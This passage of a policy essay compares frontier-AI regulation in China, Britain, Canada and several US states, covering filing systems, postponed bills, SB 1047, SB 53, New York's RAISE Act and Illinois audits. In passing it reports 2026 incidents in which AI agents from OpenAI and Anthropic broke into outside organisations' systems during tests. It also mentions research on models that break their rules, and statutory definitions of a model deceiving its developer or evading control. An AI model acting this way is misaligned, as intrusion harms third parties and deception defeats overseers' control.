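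This weakens China as evidence that disclosure produces good standards. Officials probably learned something from the filings, but TC260-003 doesn't explain why the pass mark is 90% or say whether any company's filing influenced it. China better supports the narrower claim that a regulator with a filing system can put a new standard into use quickly, because officials didn't need a vote in the legislature and companies already had to submit an assessment.

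### Proposals for severe risks

The same committee addressed severe risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. The framework sorts risks into those that come from the technology itself and those that come from its use, and suggests measures against each. A second version, published in September 2025, gives more attention to loss of human control and to the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also proposes grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Neither version is binding or contains a pass mark like those in TC260-003.

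In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a voluntary risk management framework for frontier models. It resembles the safety frameworks of American developers and proposes "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

The one binding addition is very general. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reported that a draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, then going to its second reading, called for better ethical standards, stronger monitoring of security risks and tighter AI safety regulation. The legislature adopted the amendment that month, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives the government a firmer basis for future rules but does not specify which tests developers must run.

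In October 2026 the Communist Party and the cabinet issued guidelines on high-tech industry that call for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* quotes the aim of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The guidelines are instructions to officials, and much of the text is about promoting AI and preventing wasteful investment. China has named most of the severe risks that worry Western governments, but its numerical tests are for other things.

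### The plan for one AI law

China's cabinet, the State Council, announced in 2023 that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law. That August, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published their own model law, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) discussed. The model law would have required permits for higher-risk AI products and services on a "negative list", and only filing for the rest. This would have added an approval step, similar to the one for drugs, to a system that had begun with disclosure.

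The State Council listed a draft AI law among its preparatory projects in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it replaced the entry with a promise to advance legislation for the "sound development" of AI. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued that this was not a retreat. According to Geopolitechs, she said the new wording made room for several laws on data, algorithms and particular uses alongside a general one. She pointed out that other Chinese laws had dropped off annual plans and passed later, though we can't infer from them how long an AI law will take.

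Supporters of a general AI law say the existing rules don't form a complete system. Quan Heng, a legislator from Shanghai, and several colleagues proposed a general law in 2025. They argued that national laws on data and personal information each cover only one element of AI, and that local rules rank too low to control services that operate across regions. Their proposal would divide AI uses into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk groups, much as the EU does. Zhang also wants a unified law eventually, because narrow rules can't settle basic questions such as who is liable for harm.

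The main argument for waiting is that it helps industry grow. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on China's 15th Five-Year Plan argues that the state often puts off sweeping laws until problems are visible, systematic and politically important. This tolerance helped China's early internet companies to grow, and the contributor sees a similar stance towards generative AI. But a sudden crackdown later can frighten investors. *Geopolitechs* suggests that officials can find something between today's patchwork and a full AI law, and considers a close copy of the EU's act unlikely.

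Chinese officials were confident enough to set detailed limits on content, but they put off a general law that might slow the industry. Their reason for waiting differs from the usual argument for disclosure first, which is that lawmakers don't yet know what to require.

In 2026 the cabinet and the legislature gave the project different priority:

- In March the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026).
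- In April the committee revised its legislative plan for the year, which schedules 15 bills for further debate and 19 for a first reading. None is an AI law. AI appears among the preparatory projects, which officials are to research and draft promptly, with debate to follow if circumstances allow. The 2025 plan had used nearly the same words.
- In May the State Council's plan called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, as well as on rules for data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The party's Central Committee had approved that plan, as techieray (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, notes.

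The return of the word "comprehensive" gives some support to Zhang's view that the government hadn't given up. But a cabinet plan to speed up drafting doesn't put a bill before the legislature. Meanwhile, an official in the legislature's research office had signalled a "tailored approach", as MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes it.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court began to fill part of the gap by issuing 24 provisions on how judges should apply existing laws to AI disputes. It noted that China still had no comprehensive AI law. Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes* explains that a company is generally liable only if it was at fault, unless another law sets a stricter rule. Judges must consider the risks involved and the measures the developer and provider took. A company's results under the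 recommended standards could become evidence of those measures, which would give the tests some legal weight outside the filing system. However, a judge would learn little from those results about a model's ability to help with a weapon.

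## Britain and Canada: laws promised for a later date

Unlike China, Britain and Canada had no existing filing duty to which a regulator could add numerical tests. Britain relied on voluntary arrangements and promised binding rules later, while Canada tried to pass an AI law that left most of its contents for officials to fill in afterwards. By December 2026, neither country had a general AI law or binding safety rules for frontier developers.

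### Britain's principles without a duty

Britain's plan began with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the government's technology department, DSIT. It gave existing regulators, such as the competition and data protection authorities, five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest harmful outcomes. "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation," the government wrote, in a passage that FE News reprinted. A later law might require regulators to consider the principles, but the government said in its press release that this would wait until "parliamentary time allows".

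This duty would have been a modest step, binding regulators rather than developers, but the government still postponed it. The consultation received 409 written responses, and most of those who answered the question about the duty supported it. Some worried that nobody could enforce the principles without a law, while others warned that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and innovation. In its reply, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government sided with the second group. It still expected to introduce the duty, but only after reviewing how regulators managed without it.

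The duty had not become law by December 2026. The approach still has defenders, including Lord Harper, a Conservative peer who served in the government that devised it. He told the House of Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should weigh the principles against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work involves AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

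### The conditions for binding rules

The 2024 response also made a case for binding rules on developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI", roughly equivalent to frontier models in American laws. DSIT argued that these models fit no single regulator's remit and that existing law usually applies to the company that uses an AI system, not the one that built the model. It gave the example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model. The model was trained on biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant. The applicant would probably have a claim only against the accountancy firm, which could not have found or fixed the fault.

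DSIT suggested identifying the models by training computation combined with tests of dangerous capabilities. Their developers might have to disclose information about training data, manage risks and meet standards of corporate governance. But the government would consider legislating only if it concluded that:

- "existing mitigations were no longer adequate", and it had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
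- it was not "sufficiently confident that voluntary measures would be implemented effectively by all relevant parties";
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively;
- binding measures would significantly reduce risk "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a similar test only for licensing, but DSIT applied its conditions to every binding measure, including disclosure. Delaying disclosure rules made the second condition hard to meet, because a developer that quietly drops a voluntary commitment has no duty to tell anyone. The conditions also set no number or date and named no independent judge. Ministers would decide when each condition was met, and they could always dispute whether the last one had been.

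### How the promised bill slipped

DSIT promised an update on the new duties by the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost the general election that July. Labour went further in its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, saying it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, says that a draft was due by the end of 2024 but none appeared.

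The planned bill was narrow and would have required companies to submit large language models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. The government delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and to avoid putting off investors. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, instead planned a "comprehensive" bill for the next session of Parliament. It would also cover copyright, which the government was fighting over with musicians and other artists.

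One argument for a broader bill appears in evidence published by the UK Parliament, where a witness complained that ministers had described their target as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would do little about systems such as ChatGPT. The broader bill didn't appear either. Kyle had promised to consult on the proposals "shortly", but more than a year later the government still hadn't done so, as PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* complained.

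When a member of Parliament asked for a timetable in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department, replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That July in the Lords, a minister answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth" bill and to the institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government had said in 2024 that it needed to understand the risks better, but by 2026 it no longer gave a specific reason for the delay.

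### Britain's position in December 2026

The British government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government declined to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support, and this one was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On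 The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

By October AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. That month Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government looked at adding AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She said incident reporting might apply only to the victims. If an agent escaped from a developer's test and attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack but the developer might not.

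At the end of November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warned of AI systems that could build their successors without human control. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for that agreement, including that developers tell governments and the public about risks and incidents, and that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. California had already made some of this disclosure compulsory. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent, and the announcement doesn't mention an AI bill.

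### What the AI Security Institute could do without a law

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, as it was originally called, in 2023 to test advanced models, research how to make them safer and share what it learned. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said the institute "is not a regulator" and that its tests would not certify any system as safe, because it wasn't clear that the available methods could justify doing so.

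The voluntary approach produced more than its critics might expect. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the government asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies. All seven did, almost two years before California made them compulsory. The institute began testing models soon after it opened, and has since published research on "cheating", in which a model pursues something outside its task or breaks its rules. The institute found that cheating could become more damaging and harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's account of the Sobel bill. It also briefed Burnham on the risks before his November warning and is preparing international standards for discussion at the G20.

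Britain therefore built expertise inside government without a disclosure law, which weakens the claim that regulators need one to learn. The institute learned by testing models itself, and a regulator that only received companies' reports would probably have learned less.

But the institute needs others' permission to test models. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By October 2026 the institute had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could not have forced the US government to allow the tests, but it could have kept untested models off the British market. A developer unable to satisfy both governments might then have withheld its models from Britain.

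The institute also can't make a developer act on a bad result. If it ran the pathogen trial described earlier and found the same 20-point gain, it could warn ministers and urge the developer to add a filter. The developer could still release the model unchanged, and the public would have no right to see the result. In his October speech, Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they can't adequately control, but no AI law gave him the power to stop them.

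### Canada's framework bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also proposed privacy reforms. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce risks of harm and bias, keep records, publish a plain-language description of each system and tell the minister about serious harm. The act would have been a baseline law with a general duty to reduce risk, much like the combination Schuett and colleagues favour.

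The bill left the criteria for a high-impact system to regulations that nobody had written, so members of Parliament couldn't tell in 2022 whether it covered recruitment tools, chatbots or news feeds. The regulations would also have settled much of what companies had to do to assess and reduce risks. The government expected the regulations to take at least two years after the bill passed.

Leaving detail to officials keeps a law flexible. The FRONTIER Act does this too, but its text specifies which models it covers. Critics of the Canadian bill, including academics and civil liberties groups, objected that Parliament was being asked to approve a framework without substance. They also objected that the ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry would write the rules and enforce them through a commissioner who would be one of its own officials.

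The Canadian government conceded part of the argument in autumn 2023. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used for employment decisions, biometric identification and online content moderation. He also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems, which the original bill, written before ChatGPT, hadn't addressed. Their developers would have had to assess and reduce risks before release and help people recognise AI-generated content.

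These changes added much of the content the bill had lacked, but they came more than a year after its introduction, when a committee was already studying it. The committee spent its time in 2024 on the privacy part and never voted on the AI part. The bill died when the session of Parliament ended on 6 January 2025, the day Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister.

### What replaced it

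Trudeau's party, the Liberals, won the election that April under Mark Carney. Evan Solomon, the new AI minister, suggested that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs*). He promised a national AI strategy by the end of 2025, but it did not appear until June 2026.

That month the government also introduced two bills. CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026) describes both. Bill C-34 mainly concerns children's use of social media, but it would also require AI chatbot companies to act "responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for conversations about suicide or violence. Bill C-36, on privacy, would make organisations disclose how they use automated systems in significant decisions about people. Neither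 bill is aimed at the severe risks of frontier models.

Like the 2022 Act, both bills leave important details for later. C-34 lets the cabinet decide which social media platforms to cover and a new regulator decide which age-checking methods are good enough. Solomon says C-36 will deal with "surveillance pricing", in which a shop uses a customer's personal data to set a price. The bill doesn't use the term, and he would have the regulator define it in guidance. The regulator would take 18 months to set up, so CityNews' *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026) says rules are unlikely before then. In Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, says C-34 could be an important first step if officials work out the details well.

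### Why the later laws didn't come

Elections only partly explain the delays. The Canadian bill, including its privacy part, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. The same party then returned to power and revived privacy reform, but not the AI Act. In Britain, the 2024 election brought in a government that had promised more than its predecessor, so the change of government can explain a delay of some months but not the two years that followed.

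The evidence of pressure from Washington is fairly direct in Britain, where the government reportedly delayed its narrow bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. The Canadian bill died two weeks before Trump took office, so such pressure can't explain its failure. It may have influenced the decision not to bring back the AI part, but Solomon's stated reason was that Canada's economy should benefit from AI.

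Industry's role is harder to establish. DSIT reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the British approach when it consisted of principles and voluntary measures, so the government had little reason to fear that waiting would displease them. In Canada, critics said that the task force advising on the new strategy leaned too heavily towards industry. Neither point shows that companies blocked a bill. The governments' choices about what else to include in their bills may have mattered as much. Canada put its AI rules in the same bill as a contested privacy reform, and Britain gave up a narrow testing bill for a broad one that would also have covered the copyright dispute.

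The lack of a baseline law explains the British case better than the Canadian one. When AI agents began attacking real organisations in 2026, Britain had no AI statute to amend and no published draft to work from, so ministers turned to a cybersecurity bill that happened to be in Parliament. Senator Kefauver, by contrast, already had a drug bill when the thalidomide scandal broke. In Canada, the baseline law itself failed to pass, and leaving its contents for later had made it harder to defend.

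Britain and Canada show how easily a government can postpone a second law when no statute sets a date for it. The EU had to amend its act to postpone the high-risk rules, whereas British ministers could delay their bill simply by not writing it. Two countries are too few to show how likely a second law is in general.

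## California, New York and Illinois: published safety frameworks, then audits

Three American states passed AI laws while Britain and Canada delayed theirs. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the state enacted a disclosure law, SB 53, instead. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which adds yearly outside audits from 2028.

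### SB 1047 and its safety duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The duties began before training. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to promptly shut down every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. Its measures had to meet the developer's duty of reasonable care and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

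Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also could not release the model, or use it for anything except training and evaluation, if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The bill set no numerical limit on risk. If the state's attorney general sued, a court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The court could have considered the protocol's quality, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. Casper and colleagues later recommended this kind of comparison and found it in none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed. In the earlier pathogen example, the developer would have had to defend its 25-point limit in court, which would have been difficult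 if its competitors had chosen 10 points.

Several other duties supported these:

- From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with all the safety duties, including reasonable care.
- A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general, which included an assessment of the risk that the protocol was insufficient.
- The developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.
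- Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

If a violation harmed people or property, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

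### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified. He gave three main reasons for rejecting SB 1047.

He first objected to choosing models by cost and computation. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so a law for only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Finally, he wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology and rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He pointed to federal and state agencies' work on assessing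 the risks, and to more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

The first two objections apply equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of how people use the model. His positions may be consistent, because a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light, as Heim and Koessler argue. His decision to sign SB 53 suggests that he objected less to the threshold than to how heavy the attached duties were.

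Newsom's demand for evidence is the usual argument for disclosure first. After the veto, he convened the academics who wrote the California report, and SB 53 drew on their recommendation of transparency. But his letter doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough, and neither do the British government's conditions for binding rules.

### How SB 53 shrank

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 was less demanding from the start and lost several duties in the legislature, according to two 2025 analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In July 2025 the committee added yearly compliance audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill had lost the audits and much else. In its second analysis, the committee attributed the cuts to opponents' concerns.

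| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that poses an unreasonable risk | No release, and no use beyond training and evaluation | No ban | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Financial test, in addition to 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
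| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Covered by the general duties | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Who can change which developers are covered | A state agency | The attorney general, within limits | The legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

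The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, still opposed the bill in September. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it further, though the Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Anthropic supported it.

SB 1047 would have let an agency revise the compute thresholds every year with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Under the final SB 53, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so if models trained with less computation become dangerous, the legislature has to vote again before the law covers them.

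### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control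 of its developer or user. Information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. They include how it sets capability thresholds and reduces risks, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from its internal use of a model. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

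Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. For a smaller developer, the report needs little more than contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may leave out trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they left out and why, and keep the full document for five years.

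The report doesn't have to include the amount of computation used in training, so outsiders can't easily tell which models the act covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, above the threshold in May 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also names Google and Anthropic among the developers that the state laws and the EU's AI Act govern. Requiring developers to publish the amount would show which models are covered, at least for developers that acknowledge crossing the threshold.

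Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering the incident. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they notify the office of. The public has no right to see any of these reports.

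The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

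The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of these protections includes contractors, but the legislature had removed them from the bill. Other employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which METR says covers anyone in the state who reports a violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the risk team could therefore safely report that the company had broken its framework, but might have no violation to report if the company was following a dangerously weak one.

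Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that cap is 0.2% of revenue. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a report or disclose an incident.

The Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions is also narrow. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the act will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that they are covered. It recommends who should be covered, but isn't required to recommend whether safety frameworks should have to meet a minimum standard.

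### Why a weak framework is lawful

Two provisions of SB 53 together make a weak safety framework lawful if the developer follows it honestly. Section 22757.12 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the ten subjects. Section 22757.15 then lists what the state can penalise:

- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
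- failing to report an incident;
- failing to comply with the developer's own framework.

The list doesn't include choosing a bad limit. If the developer in the pathogen example had set its limit at 60 percentage points, it could lawfully release, without adding safeguards, a model that raised novices' success rate by 55 points, as long as it published the limit and the result and kept the other promises in its framework.

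The act uses the word "adequacy" only in requiring developers to describe how they review the adequacy of their own safeguards before a release. The legislature also found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but that finding explains the law's purpose and doesn't create a duty that the attorney general could enforce. The Assembly committee likewise read the bill as setting no particular standards and requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

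The developer still faces some legal risk. If it knew that a 55-point gain was dangerous and told the public that the model was safe, it could be penalised for a misleading statement, although the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models. But the act leaves duties under other laws in place, so victims could still sue for negligence and use the published framework as evidence, though only after someone had been hurt.

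A developer can also loosen its framework. If its model exceeded a limit of 25 points, for example, the developer could apparently raise the limit to 35, release the model, and publish the new limit afterwards, because it has 30 days to publish a change. A court might decide that only the published version counts. Even then, the developer could publish the looser limit first and release the model the same day. It would have to give a reason for the change, but the act doesn't require the reason to be sound.

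### What counts as an incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but its first public summaries aren't due until January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will then publish anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general will do the same for reports from employees. Officials may pass individual incident reports to the legislature sooner. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to use the incident reports to write a stricter law in 2026 had to wait for the 2027 summaries.

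The summaries could also leave out some of the most useful cases. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
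- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

The 2026 attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, described earlier, may fall outside all four definitions. The first three don't seem to fit because, as far as is known, nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth might cover OpenAI's agents if they deceived the company, though OpenAI could reply that the test was meant to bring out hacking. The fourth fits the Claude case poorly, because a testing partner had left the model connected to the internet by mistake. A developer could reasonably conclude that the act didn't require it to report at least some of these attacks.

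SB 1047 would probably have covered them, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, described in the Assembly committee's first analysis, counted a loss of control that damaged property. It also counted any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The September amendments limited some categories to incidents that had caused harm.

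I think limiting reports to serious harm was the most damaging cut to SB 53 for anyone who supports disclosure as a first step. Near misses show how safeguards fail before people die, and reports of them are what a regulator most needs when it writes a standard. The limit spares companies from reporting trivial failures, but lawmakers could have done that by listing the near misses companies must report, such as an agent entering another organisation's computers without permission.

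### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the amendments replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law but kept several important provisions of the original.

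| | Before the amendments | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models and developers covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some cheaper models distilled from them | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
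| Loss of control over a model | Not a separate category of risk | Included |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Probably removed |

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks New York's lawmakers initially covered distilled models because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. It suggests they later dropped the category because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models. An early version of the bill also required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers, but both provisions were later removed.

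The ban on release was the only part of RAISE that set a minimum standard, though a vague one, and it appears to have been removed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has sections on transparency requirements, reporting, violations, developer disclosure and rule-making, and no section heading mentions a limit on release. METR describes the amended act as very similar to SB 53, apart from requiring more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports, and lists no ban. A short clause could still contain one, but keeping it would be odd, since the amendments were meant to bring the act into line with California's and to answer a complaint about vagueness.

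If the ban is gone, New York moved from a safety duty to disclosure within one bill, much as California had done across two bills. Schuett and colleagues recommend a general safety duty at this stage because nobody can yet write specific rules. Hochul objected to the lack of specificity, which is the usual drawback of such a duty. Lawmakers could have answered her objection by listing the factors a court should weigh, as SB 1047 did.

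The amended act is stronger than SB 53 in two ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Department of Financial Services also has broad powers to make rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The department might use these powers to require more useful disclosures without a new vote in the legislature. It is much less certain that a court would let the department set a limit on risk if lawmakers had just removed one.

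### The Illinois audit

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, covers the same developers and risks as California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. METR explains how the audit works:

1. Each year a large developer hires an independent auditor who is competent in the safety of frontier models. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings.
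2. The developer provides everything the auditor reasonably needs. It may insist on confidentiality and make the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises.
3. The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed its safety framework, and whether it has published the required model reports.
4. The audit report states whether the developer has substantially complied. It describes any material departures, the reasons for them and how to correct them, and it assesses the developer's internal controls.
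5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The redacted copy also goes to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, who can ask for the full version.

The Illinois audit checks compliance, and METR stresses that it doesn't test whether the models are safe. California's SB 1047 described its audit in almost the same words, as a check of compliance with the requirements of the section. But that section required developers to take reasonable care and banned unreasonable risk, so the auditor would have had to consider whether the safeguards were good enough. The Illinois section only requires developers to write, publish and follow documents. If a state later added a safety duty to its section, the same audit could come close to assessing whether the safeguards are adequate.

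Even a compliance audit helps with enforcement. California can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, but SB 53 doesn't make anyone responsible for checking, so the attorney general depends on employees, journalists and the developers themselves to learn of violations. Developers will probably use one framework for all three states, so if an Illinois auditor reports that a developer departed from it, California and New York may be able to use the report as evidence. Redactions could make the public copy less useful.

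Like the EU, Illinois set the date of a later step in its first law. Its audits start in 2028, two years earlier than the ones California dropped. California had chosen 2030 because qualified auditors were scarce, and that shortage may remain in 2028. In September 2026, California returned to outside assessment with two more laws, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors.

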